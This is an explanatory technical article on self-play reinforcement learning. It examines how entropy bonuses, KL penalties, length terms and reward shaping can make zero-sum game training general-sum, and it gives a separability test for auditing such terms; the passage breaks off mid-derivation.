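# Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and shaping rewards in self-play: when a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum

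## Self-play, zero-sum rewards and the terms added to them

In self-play, a reinforcement learning agent learns by playing against copies or past versions of itself. Researchers have used it to build strong programs for Go, chess, poker and video games, and more recently to train language models. Usually one side wins the game and the other loses, so their rewards cancel. Training code, however, often adds other terms to the rewards, such as a bonus for varied play or a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model. Both sides can receive many of these terms at the same time. The two rewards then no longer cancel, and the best strategy in training may differ from the best strategy in the game the designer had in mind.

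### Policies, returns and seats

A policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. The agent draws an action from these probabilities, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its expected return.

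A two-player game has two positions, such as White and Black in chess, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call seats in *GAMESMITH*. In self-play, one model can occupy both. For chess, Murphy (2024) describes the board in *Reinforcement Learning* as a pair (x, y), with the player's own pieces first and the opponent's second, and gives the same policy (y, x) when it moves for the other side. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent this way for an online strategy game in which each player searches for the other's hidden base. One network controls both players, and both players' moves from every game are used in the update.

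The update still handles one seat at a time. While improving the policy from seat 1, it treats seat 2's moves as part of the environment, then does the reverse. Li and colleagues note that the objective has to be per seat because, when one side's win is the other's loss, the return averaged over both seats is zero whatever the policy does, so it can't be maximised.

### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

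In a constant-sum game, the two seats' payoffs add up to the same number however the seats play. In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, that number is 0. In a general-sum game, the total depends on how the seats play. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent or inform on the other. In Murphy's version, each serves 1 year if both stay silent and 3 years if both inform. If only one informs, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 5 years. The total is 2, 6 or 5 years, so the prisoners have a common interest as well as a conflict.

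A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against a given opponent. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both prisoners to inform, even though they would both do better if both stayed silent.

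In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium policy can expect at least its equilibrium return against any opponent, even one built to beat it. Equilibrium play lacks this property in other games. Suppose a pair of policies is an equilibrium with expected returns of v for seat 1 and −v for seat 2. By the definition of equilibrium, no other policy earns seat 2 more than −v against seat 1's policy. Since the two returns sum to zero, seat 1 gets at least v against any opponent.

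The last step fails in a general-sum game. In the battle of the sexes, for example, a couple choose separately between opera and football. If both choose opera, the first partner gets 2 and the second gets 1; if both choose football, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Both choosing opera is an equilibrium, but opera doesn't guarantee the first partner more than 0, because the second can switch to football.

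In a zero-sum game, exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. Murphy writes it as ½[max J(π1′, π2) − min J(π1, π2′)], where J is seat 1's expected return, the maximum is over all policies π1′ for seat 1, and the minimum is over all policies π2′ for seat 2. Exploitability is 0 at equilibrium. If both seats always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, a best response wins every game from either seat, so the exploitability is ½[1 − (−1)] = 1.

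### Why designers want a zero-sum payoff

The first attraction of self-play is that the game engine determines who won and that result is the reward, so nobody has to label data or train a model to judge quality. Li and colleagues add that self-play can generate as much data as needed, and that the opponent improves along with the learner because both are the same model. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also relies on this automatic curriculum. Researchers hope that language models' skill at the games will carry over to other reasoning. In *GAMESMITH*, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it imitated a larger model's self-play, and then to 64.9 after its own self-play, so most of the gain came from imitation.

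The other attraction is the guarantee that an unexploitable policy has the best possible worst case. Such a policy is also usually a good way to play against people. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) aimed their agent DeepNash at an equilibrium for these reasons in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that a later program, Ataraxos, beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by a large margin.

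Plain self-play does not reliably reach the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that leans toward rock teaches its copy to play paper, which then teaches the learner to play scissors, and the cycle continues. Murphy notes that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but can oscillate when some information is hidden. A second problem is that a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of a long game gives very little information about which moves were good. Most of the terms engineers add address one of these two problems.

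### The added terms

Let u be the game payoff to seat 1, meaning the reward from the game's own result, so that seat 2's is −u. Let b1 and b2 be everything else the code adds for each seat. Then

U1 = u + b1

U2 = −u + b2

and the seat total, U1 + U2, is b1 + b2. The game payoff has dropped out. Where the comparison is between policies, the same letters stand for expected values. A term in the training loss counts toward b1 or b2 here just as a term in the reward does, although the two can act differently.

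An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading probability over many actions. The entropy of a policy at one decision is H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is log 3, or about 1.10, for three equally likely moves and 0 when one move is certain. Straka and colleagues subtract αH(π) from the loss, where α is a small weight. They do this because in self-play the learner is its own opponent, so the opponent changes with every update, and a policy that has collapsed early onto a narrow strategy has trouble responding. Their agent took first place in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Generic methods with this kind of regularization can also compete with specialised ones. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs and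 found that specialised game-solving algorithms failed to outperform generic policy-gradient methods. *EMAgnet* (2026) describes those generic methods as running with strong regularization toward uniform play, which is what an entropy bonus does.

A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy ρ. It is a weight times KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)), which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. With a uniform reference over n actions, the KL term equals log n − H(π), so at a single decision an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty toward uniform play, apart from a constant. Language-model training commonly uses the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning as the reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the per-token penalty as β(log π(y) − log ρ(y)) for each token y the model produces. If the policy gives a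 token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, then with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.07. The penalty there is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also gives stability and fluent text as reasons for the penalty, and writes the weight as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

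Some groups have dropped the KL penalty when training on long chains of reasoning, because they expect the model to move far from its starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that this reasoning applies mainly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. It keeps the penalty for stability and periodically resets the reference model to a recent copy of the model being trained.

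The KL term has a separate use in games. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, describe regularization toward a reference policy as the successful remedy for cycling, because it lets the current policy converge when otherwise only an average over past policies might. The reference can change during training. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses a moving average of the learner's own parameters as the reference, and measures the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(ρ‖π).

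Curiosity bonuses address the second problem, the scarcity of reward, by rewarding the agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. A simple version adds c/√N(s, a) to the reward, where N(s, a) counts how often the agent has tried action a in state s. In the strategy game above, Straka and colleagues found that a new policy on a full-size map almost never finds the enemy base, so it almost never receives a reward. They dealt with this without adding a term to the reward, by starting the bases 2 to 6 cells apart and widening the gap in stages, but not every game can be made easier in this way.

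Length and format terms are used mostly with language models, which have to express moves as text. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) gives +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss at tic-tac-toe, plus +0.05 for correct formatting and −10 for an invalid action, which also ends the episode. To keep answers concise, it adds α · min(0, 1 − (l − l_min)/(l_max − l_min)) for a response of length l, with α = 0.5, l_min = 11 and l_max = 2048. This term is zero up to a length of 2,048 and reaches −0.5, half the size of the reward for a win, at about twice that length. The invalid-action penalty is ten times the size of the penalty for a loss. Unless the code gives the other seat +10, the two seats' rewards sum to far below zero in an episode that ends this way.

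Dense shaping gives the agent rewards for progress, such as capturing pieces or gaining ground. These rewards speed up learning but can also change what the agent learns. Murphy's example is a soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping is meant to avoid this problem. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), and the agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from s to s′. When γ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel over an episode, leaving only the last score minus the first. Perolat and colleagues regard reward shaping in large games as a helpful trick that lacks theoretical foundations and is hard to tune.

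### When the total starts to move

In a game that pays +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, a designer might give each seat an extra 0.1 per turn to discourage early resignation. If seat 1 wins after T turns, U1 = 1 + 0.1T and U2 = −1 + 0.1T.

| Turns | Winner's return | Loser's return | Seat total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The two seats' rewards sum to 0.2T, so both seats can raise the total by prolonging the game. The loser of the 40-turn game receives more reward than the winner of the 10-turn game. The game is now general-sum, so equilibrium play no longer has the guarantee it had in the zero-sum game.

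The 0.1 is a per-seat term, which the code adds to one seat's reward without subtracting it from the other's. The code could instead use a subtracted term, which it adds to one seat's reward and subtracts from the other's. If the two seats earn bonuses f1 and f2, subtraction sets b1 = f1 − f2 and b2 = f2 − f1, so the seat total is zero again. For the bonus per turn, f1 and f2 are equal, so subtraction cancels it.

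A KL penalty on only one player's reward can stop a game from being zero-sum. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the penalty. In the first, a player who takes action a loses η log(π(a)/ρ(a)), where π is the player's policy, ρ is the reference policy and η is the weight, and the opponent's reward doesn't change. (This version also divides the penalty by the probability that the opponent's choices and chance lead to that point in the game.) In the second, which DeepNash used, the opponent gains exactly what the player loses, so the game stays zero-sum. For example, with η = 0.2, a player who takes an action with probability 0.9 when the reference probability is 0.5 loses about 0.12, and in the second version the opponent gains that 0.12. An entropy bonus can be handled the same way. *Blind Inverse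 Game Theory* (2025) defines a one-move game in which each player's entropy is added to that player's reward and subtracted from the other's.

Perolat and colleagues point out that their subtracted term shifts the game's equilibrium even though it keeps the game zero-sum. One of their examples is a two-move game in which seat 1 receives 1 if both seats choose their first move, 10 if both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. At equilibrium, each seat plays its first move with probability 11/13, or about 0.85. With the subtracted KL term, a uniform reference and η = 10, solving the game gives probabilities of about 0.43 for seat 1 and 0.63 for seat 2.

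A term can also change the seat total without changing how either seat should play. If each seat receives a flat 0.05 at the end of every episode, whatever it did, the seat total becomes 0.10 but every best response stays the same. An auditor who only added up the two returns would flag this harmless term and pass the KL term that moved the equilibrium. It therefore matters which parts of b1 and b2 change how a seat should play and which change only its return. One way to tell them apart is the separability test, which checks whether b1 + b2 is a sum of two parts, each depending on only one seat's policy.

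## Listing the terms and finding where each enters the update

The separability test requires a complete list of the terms in b1 and b2. These terms are often scattered across the game environment, a wrapper that checks the model's output, and the training loss. A designer or auditor can start by writing everything seat 1 receives in an episode on one line and everything seat 2 receives on another, then adding the two lines to see which terms don't cancel.

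The next step is to find where each remaining term enters the update. The same entropy bonus can train different behaviour depending on whether the code puts it in the reward or in the loss. How the code combines the two seats' gradients also matters, because one plausible method removes the game payoff and trains only on the added terms.

### What each seat receives

The shortest list is from Liu and colleagues, who train language models on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. Moves before the end of the game earn 0. At the end, one player receives 1, 0 or −1 and the other receives the negative of that, so their rewards sum to zero in every episode. Liu and colleagues set both the KL loss coefficient and the KL penalty coefficient to 0, and list no entropy coefficient among their hyperparameters.

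The discount factor there is 1. A lower one can also keep the returns from summing to zero. Suppose γ = 0.95 and discounting counts only each seat's own turns. A seat that wins on its third turn would have a return of 0.95², or about 0.90, at its first turn. An opponent that loses after two turns would have a return of −0.95 at its first turn. The total is about −0.05, even with no added term.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. They double the tic-tac-toe reward to bring it closer to the scale of the other games, so a win pays 2 and a loss −2. Each correctly formatted move earns 0.05. An invalid one costs 10 and ends the game. Each turn also earns a length term,

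0.5 · max(0, 1 − (l − 11)/(2048 − 11)),

where l is the number of tokens in the response. Eleven tokens is the shortest response with the right format, and 2,048 is the model's context window divided by 16 turns.

The published formula for this term gives a bonus for short responses, although Yuan and colleagues call it a penalty for verbosity. The bonus is 0.5 at 11 tokens, falls steadily to 0 at 2,048, and stays at 0 for longer responses. The length term in *Strat-Reasoner* has the same constants but takes a minimum where this one takes a maximum, so it only penalizes long responses. An auditor can tell whether such a term rewards short responses or penalizes long ones by evaluating it at a few lengths.

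At 500 tokens, the length term adds 0.38. With the 0.05 for a valid move, the two bonuses total about 0.43 a turn. The table gives the resulting returns in tic-tac-toe, where seat 1 moves first and the shortest possible win takes three of its turns.

| Result | Seat 1's return | Seat 2's return | Seat total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 wins on move 5 | 3.29 | −1.14 | 2.15 |
| Seat 1 wins on move 9 | 4.15 | −0.28 | 3.87 |
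| Draw after 9 moves | 2.15 | 1.72 | 3.87 |

Seat 1 gets 0.86 more reward for a slow win than for a quick one, and seat 2 loses less in the slower game. Seat 1 still gets more for a quick win than for a draw. These numbers are calculated from the published formula with an assumed response length, not from behaviour that Yuan and colleagues report. The formula does not show that the trained model prolonged its games.

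The actual incentive was probably weaker. The model trained on tic-tac-toe alone averaged about 1,700 tokens per response, and at that length the extras are only 0.14 a turn. The seat total is then 0.68 in a five-move game and 1.22 in a nine-move game, and the advantage of the slow win shrinks from 0.86 to 0.27. (The average extra would be somewhat higher if some responses ran past 2,048 tokens, because the bonus stops falling there.)

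Yuan and colleagues also trained a version without the length term. Its normalized tic-tac-toe score was 54.7, compared with 53.7 with the term, so the term had little effect on playing strength in that game. The score comes from matches against a search program and doesn't measure how long the games lasted. Without the term, the average response grew to 1,954 tokens. In small Hanabi, the share of games lost to overlong responses rose from 9.6% to 20.4%, and the score fell from 50.5 to 38.2.

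The penalty for an invalid move is harder to list because it's unclear what the opponent receives. According to the prompt, a badly formatted reply loses the game immediately. The two rewards sum to −8 if the opponent then gets the usual 2 for a win, and to −10 if it gets nothing. An auditor can find out which by forcing an invalid move and printing both rewards.

The same extras have a different effect in Kuhn poker. The deck has three cards, each player puts in one chip, and a player can then pass or bet one more. Seat 1 acts first, and acts again only if it passed and seat 2 bet. Seat 2 always has exactly one turn. At 500 tokens a turn, seat 2's extras are therefore always 0.43, while seat 1's are either 0.43 or 0.86, so the two seats' extras add up to 0.86 or 1.29. A second turn gives seat 1 an additional 0.43 chips, whereas at equilibrium it loses only 1/18 of a chip per game on average.

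The bonus makes passing first more attractive to seat 1 whatever card it holds. Kuhn poker has many equilibria, and in one of them seat 1 always passes first. That one remains an equilibrium under the bonus, since neither seat gains by deviating. The bonus eliminates the equilibria in which seat 1 sometimes bets first, because they require seat 1 to be indifferent between betting and passing with some cards.

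Some terms enter after the game has computed its rewards. Li and colleagues replay every new game under random play from 60 seeds and check that the two seats' rewards sum to zero. The check caught all six faults they planted to break this property. They specify no KL or entropy term, but their training code adds −1.5 to the return for a response longer than 15,360 tokens. A win with one such response therefore returns −0.5, which is worse than a draw, and the two seats' returns sum to −1.5. The check on the game can't detect this penalty, so an auditor should log the returns at the point where the update uses them.

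### Terms in the reward and terms in the loss

A reward counts toward the return of every earlier action in the episode, so adding an entropy bonus to the reward gives an action credit for leading to later positions where the policy has high entropy. Putting the same bonus in the loss changes only the action probabilities at positions the agent has already reached.

The difference shows up in the gradient. Let H_t be the policy's entropy at step t, and suppose the aim is to maximise the expected sum of H_t over an episode. With no discount, the gradient of that sum is the expected value of

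Σ_t ∇H_t + Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · (H_{t+1} + H_{t+2} + …).

The first sum spreads out the action probabilities at each position. The second makes an action more likely when high entropy follows it. An entropy term in the reward produces both sums, but one in the loss produces only the first.

Suppose a player chooses between left and right. Left leads to a position with a single legal move and a payoff of 1. Right leads to a position with eight equally good moves and a payoff of 0.9. The entropy weight α is 0.1 in both versions. In the loss version, the player compares payoffs of 1 and 0.9, and the entropy term at this decision makes it choose right about 27% of the time. In the reward version, the entropy at the later position adds 0.1 · log 8, or about 0.21, to the value of right, raising it to 1.11. The player now prefers right and chooses it about 75% of the time.

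Soft actor-critic, an algorithm often used to control robots, treats entropy as an additional reward (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*). Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm common in both games and language-model training, usually includes its entropy term in the loss, as in Straka and colleagues' agent.

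Ota and colleagues study a board-game algorithm, KLENT, that uses entropy and KL terms but keeps both out of the returns. At each position, it finds the policy π′ that maximises

Σ π′(a)Q(a) − β KL(π′‖π) + αH(π′),

where π is the current policy and Q(a) is the estimated return after action a. The solution makes π′(a) proportional to exp((Q(a) + β log π(a))/(α + β)). The estimates of Q learn only from game results of +1, 0 and −1.

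Once training settles, π′ and π are the same policy. Taking logarithms gives (α + β) log π(a) = Q(a) + β log π(a) + a constant. The β terms cancel, so π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). The KL term slows changes in the policy but doesn't affect where it settles, because the term's reference moves with the policy. The entropy term does affect where it settles. With α = 0.03, the value in the experiments, a move worth 0.1 less than another receives about 1/28 of the other's probability.

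Ota and colleagues prove that KLENT converges to this policy in two-player zero-sum games of bounded length, and that the policy approaches a Nash equilibrium as α goes to 0. For any fixed α above 0, the policy generally isn't a Nash equilibrium. The two seats' returns still sum to zero throughout training, because the entropy term is never added to them.

An entropy term in the loss was enough to keep KLENT's play varied. Without it, the policy in Animal Shogi, a small variant of Japanese chess, became almost deterministic, and its win rate rose to 75% before declining. This comparison doesn't measure how an entropy reward would have performed, because it only tests the loss term against no entropy term. The full version of KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% across five board games after 75 million simulator evaluations, while the strongest competing method needed 300 million.

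A KL penalty can likewise enter through the reward or the loss. Many language-model pipelines subtract a per-token penalty from the reward, so a penalty on one token also lowers the return of every earlier token. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) usually puts the KL term in the loss, where it doesn't change the advantage, the number that determines how strongly the update favours or discourages an output. GRPO computes the advantage by sampling a group of outputs, subtracting the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Yuan and colleagues, who use a variant of GRPO, put KL in the loss with a weight of 0.2 and set the entropy weight to 0.

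Suppose two moves in a language-model game lead to the same result. After the first move, the model writes 20 tokens, each with twice the probability that the reference policy gives it. After the second, its token probabilities match the reference policy's. With β = 0.1, the penalty on the 20 tokens is 20 · 0.1 · log 2, or about 1.39. If the penalty is in the return, the first move's return is 1.39 lower than the second's, a gap larger than the difference between a win and a draw when a win gives a reward of 1. If the penalty is in the loss, the two moves have equal returns, and the update pulls only the 20 later tokens toward the reference.

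When the KL penalty is part of the return, a player has an incentive to avoid positions that call for unusual text. The opponent's moves also affect which positions come up, so the expected penalty can depend on both players' policies.

Whether subtracting the opponent's term can make the game zero-sum again also depends on whether the term enters through the reward or the loss. Subtracting seat 2's entropy from seat 1's reward gives seat 1 a reason to steer toward positions where seat 2 has few good moves. In the loss, the same subtraction does nothing to seat 1's policy, because seat 2's entropy at a given position doesn't depend on seat 1's action probabilities. If both seats share one set of parameters, the loss terms −α(H1 − H2) for seat 1 and −α(H2 − H1) for seat 2 add up to zero, so the original entropy bonus disappears from the update too.

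The table lists the terms by location for the four systems.

| System | Game payoff | Added to the return | Added to the policy update only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1, 0 or −1 | None | None (KL weight 0) |
| Yuan and colleagues, tic-tac-toe | 2, 0 or −2 | 0.05 per valid move, −10 for an invalid one, up to 0.5 per turn for brevity | KL, weight 0.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 1, 0 or −1 | −1.5 for an overlong response | None |
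| Ota and colleagues | 1, 0 or −1 | None | Entropy, weight 0.03; KL to the current policy, weight 0.1 |

### How the update combines the seats

The self-play update sums the two seats' gradients, each computed with the opponent held fixed. Li and colleagues hold the opponent fixed by having the model play a copy of itself and blocking gradients through the copy.

Let ∂1 and ∂2 be the derivatives with respect to seat 1's and seat 2's policies. The update is then

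∂1(u + b1) + ∂2(−u + b2).

The game payoff u remains in the update because each seat's return is differentiated with the other seat's policy held fixed. If the code instead added the two returns before differentiating with respect to the shared parameters, u would cancel in the sum, leaving only b1 + b2.

A small game shows how much this matters. Each player either attacks or waits. A player who attacks while the other waits wins 1 from the other, and any other combination is a draw. If seat 1 attacks with probability p and seat 2 with probability q, seat 1's expected payoff is p − q. Now suppose each player also gets a bonus of 0.3 for waiting:

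U1 = p − q + 0.3(1 − p)

U2 = q − p + 0.3(1 − q)

With the opponent held fixed, each seat gains 0.7 per unit of extra attack probability, so training leads to attacking, which is also the right strategy in the original game. Because the seats share a policy, p = q, and their returns sum to 0.6(1 − p). The derivative of this sum with respect to p is −0.6, so code that differentiates the sum trains the model never to attack.

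The per-seat update also leaves out the effect of seat 2's moves on b1 and of seat 1's moves on b2, so a seat gets no credit for helping its opponent earn a bonus. It can still learn behaviour that raises both bonuses if that behaviour raises its own, such as prolonging the game when every turn earns a bonus.

Policy-gradient code normally keeps the seats separate by multiplying the log-probability of each seat's moves by that seat's own return. Liu and colleagues do this for every turn and sum the results over both roles. The separation fails if the code scores a single output from both sides.

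*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the game signal can then vanish completely. In its task, the model reads a payoff table and writes a strategy for each of the two players in one response. One could try to train the model by scoring each response twice, as the row player with reward r and as the column player with reward −r, and putting both rewards into the same GRPO group.

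With G responses, the group contains the 2G rewards r1, …, rG, −r1, …, −rG. Their mean is 0, and their standard deviation σ is the square root of the average of r². Response k has an advantage of r_k/σ as the row player and −r_k/σ as the column player (both are 0 if every reward is 0). Both advantages multiply the same gradient, ∇log π(y_k), because the text y_k is the same in both roles. The two contributions therefore cancel for every response in every batch, and the model learns nothing about the game. A KL term in the loss does not cancel and still pulls the model toward the reference policy.

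The same algebra shows what happens to a bonus. Suppose response k receives a bonus b_k in both roles, for instance for being short. Its rewards are r_k + b_k and −r_k + b_k. The group mean is the average bonus b̄, and the sum of the response's two advantages is

2(b_k − b̄)/σ, where σ² = average of r² + variance of b.

The game reward now appears only in σ, so it affects the size of the step, while the bonus alone determines the direction.

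For example, two responses have row rewards of 1 and −1 and bonuses of 0.1 and 0.3. The column rewards are −1 and 1, and each response's bonus is added to both its row and column rewards. The four resulting rewards are 1.1, −0.9, −0.7 and 1.3, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.005. The first response's advantages add up to about −0.2 and the second's to about +0.2, so the update favours the second response because it has the larger bonus. Swapping the two row rewards would give the same sums.

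Separate groups for the two roles wouldn't fix this if both groups contained the same responses. The row and column rewards would have different means but equal standard deviations, so r_k would cancel again. Subtraction wouldn't help either, because a bonus with opposite signs in the two roles cancels along with the game payoff.

The theorem doesn't cover systems that give the two roles separate copies of the policy or different normalization groups. It also doesn't apply to the turn-based games above, because each role writes its own responses to its own positions, so the two roles' advantages multiply different gradients. Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each response once, according to how close its pair of strategies is to equilibrium. To test for the fault, an auditor can set the weight of every added term to zero and compute the gradient on batches that contain both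 wins and losses. If the gradient is exactly zero on every such batch, the code has cancelled the game payoff.

### What baselines remove

Most policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from the actual return before updating the policy. In self-play, the two roles often have different expected returns because many games favour the player who moves first. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average of returns for each game and role. After an episode with return R, they update the average b to 0.95b + 0.05R and use R − b as the advantage.

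Suppose seat 1 averages 0.2 and seat 2 averages −0.2. A win then has an advantage of 0.8 for seat 1 and 1.2 for seat 2, because it is further above seat 2's average. Between about 100 and 200 steps into training without these baselines, Liu and colleagues' model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only answers, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, its responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

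Yuan and colleagues got a less dramatic result when they replaced their per-role averages with a single average for both roles. Their tic-tac-toe model's score rose from 75.3 to 82.7 as first player and fell from 32.1 to 31.2 as second player. They conclude that separating the roles is critical only in games where the two players' returns are distributed differently.

A baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update. If b doesn't depend on the action, its expected contribution to the gradient is b Σ π(a)∇log π(a). Since π(a)∇log π(a) is ∇π(a), this equals b times the gradient of Σ π(a), which is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1. A baseline therefore can't remove an incentive created by an added term.

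A flat bonus of 0.05 per episode raises every return by 0.05, and the running average soon rises by the same amount, so the advantages go back to what they were. Per-role baselines, which keep a separate average for each seat, also remove any constant difference between the seats. An example is the nine-move draw above, where seat 1 earns 0.43 more than seat 2 only because it has one more turn.

The difference between a quick win and a slow win remains in the advantages. Yuan and colleagues add up the rewards from each turn to the end of the game, then subtract one average taken over all of that role's turns. Suppose the batch contains one three-turn win and one five-turn win for seat 1, at 500 tokens a response. The sums for the quick win are 3.29, 2.86 and 2.43, and those for the slow win run from 4.15 down to 2.43. The average of all eight is 3.13, so the first move has an advantage of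 0.16 in the quick win and 1.02 in the slow win. The gap of 0.86 equals the difference in extras. Without the extras, all eight sums would be 2 and every advantage would be 0.

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can greatly amplify a small bonus. Consider a group of four draws whose only rewards are bonuses of 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Two losses and two wins with no bonuses would give the same advantages. The bonus weight in the configuration file is therefore a poor guide to the bonus's influence when many groups contain identical game results. The methods of Liu and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues subtract a mean without dividing, which leaves the 0.02 difference between bonuses unchanged.

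Some quantities in the code that look like added terms are part of the baseline. Li and colleagues subtract half of V(s) from each advantage, where V(s) is a rough estimate of how good the current position is for the player to move. The position is fixed before the player chooses its action, so the subtraction doesn't change the expected update and doesn't belong in b1 or b2. A score for the resulting position would depend on the action, so it would belong on the list.

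## When an added term leaves the equilibria unchanged

A seat can change only its own policy, so if the code adds an amount to seat 1's reward that depends only on what seat 2 does, all of seat 1's policies gain the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the example of paying player 1 an extra 10 dollars whenever player 2 plays its third strategy. The payment gives player 1 no reason to play differently. The separability test follows from this fact.

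### The separability test

Let S(π1, π2) be the expected value of b1 + b2 when the seats use policies π1 and π2. The added terms pass the test if there are functions f and g such that

S(π1, π2) = f(π1) + g(π2)

for every pair of policies. The game then has the same best responses, and therefore the same equilibria, as some zero-sum game. To see why, subtract g(π2) from seat 1's return and f(π1) from seat 2's:

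V1 = u + b1 − g(π2)

V2 = −u + b2 − f(π1)

V1 and V2 add up to b1 + b2 − f(π1) − g(π2), which is 0, so they define a zero-sum game. Seat 1 cannot affect g(π2), so the same policies maximise V1 and U1 against a given opponent. The same holds for seat 2 and f(π1).

The zero-sum game in this proof need not be the one the designer started with. Take the attack-or-wait game from the previous section, where a player who attacks while the other waits wins 1 from the other. Suppose each seat also gets a bonus c for waiting. If the seats attack with probabilities p and q, then S = c(1 − p) + c(1 − q), which passes. Seat 1's payoff in the matching zero-sum game is

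V1 = p − q + c(1 − p) − c(1 − q) = (1 − c)(p − q).

With c = 0.3, both seats should still attack, but with c = 1.5 both should wait, which is the opposite of correct play in the original game. The bonus passes the test in both cases. To be sure that a term leaves the original best responses unchanged, a designer needs the stricter condition that b1 depends only on seat 2's policy and b2 only on seat 1's, apart from constants.

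If the code instead gives the bonus to both seats only when both wait, then S = 2c(1 − p)(1 − q). This product can't be split into f(p) + g(q), so the term fails the test. With c = 0.3, the equilibrium stays the same, because attacking a waiting opponent still earns 1 and waiting earns only 0.3. With c = 1.5, waiting becomes the best response to waiting, while attacking remains the best response to attacking. There are now three equilibria: both seats wait, both attack, or each attacks with probability 1/3. Each seat's expected payoffs in these are 1.5, 0 and about 0.67, so both seats do best in the equilibrium where they wait. A term that fails the test may therefore give the seats something to gain by cooperating, depending on its size.

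An auditor can check separability without finding f and g. Choose two policies for each seat and compute

S(π1, π2) − S(π1′, π2) − S(π1, π2′) + S(π1′, π2′).

If S is separable, the terms cancel and the result is 0. Conversely, if the result is 0 for every choice of policies, S is separable, with f(π1) = S(π1, π2′) and g(π2) = S(π1′, π2) − S(π1′, π2′) for any fixed π1′ and π2′. In the attack-or-wait game, comparing "always wait" with "always attack" for each seat gives 2c for the joint bonus and 0 for the individual one. When the values of S are averages from sampled episodes, a result clearly different from 0 disproves separability, but a result near 0 for a few policies doesn't prove it.

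The test misses some games that are equivalent to zero-sum ones. If the code doubles seat 2's payoffs, so that U1 = u and U2 = −2u, the sum is −u, which usually isn't separable. But doubling a seat's payoffs doesn't change its best responses, so an auditor should also look for a positive weight γ that makes U1 + γU2 separable. Here γ = ½ works. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, give a procedure for finding such a weight from the two seats' payoff tables.

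Moulin and Vial (1978) introduced this wider class in *Strategically zero-sum games*. They studied correlation schemes, such as having a mediator privately recommend an action to each player. They showed that, for a large family of these schemes, the strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which no scheme can improve on an equilibrium where every action has positive probability.

Tewolde proves that if a transformation changes each payoff separately and preserves the equilibria of every game, it can only multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add amounts that depend only on the opponents' choices. Other terms can still be harmless in a particular game, as the individual bonus of 0.3 for waiting was.

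### Entropy bonuses and quantal response equilibrium

In a one-move game, both seats choose an action at the same time and the game ends. Let x and y be their action probabilities, and let A be the table of seat 1's payoffs, so that its expected payoff is x′Ay. An entropy bonus for each seat, with weight τ, gives

U1 = x′Ay + τH(x)

U2 = −x′Ay + τH(y).

The seat total is τH(x) + τH(y). This varies with the policies, so the game is general-sum. It nevertheless passes the separability test, because each entropy depends on one seat's policy. Its equilibria are those of the zero-sum game in which seat 1 maximises, and seat 2 minimises,

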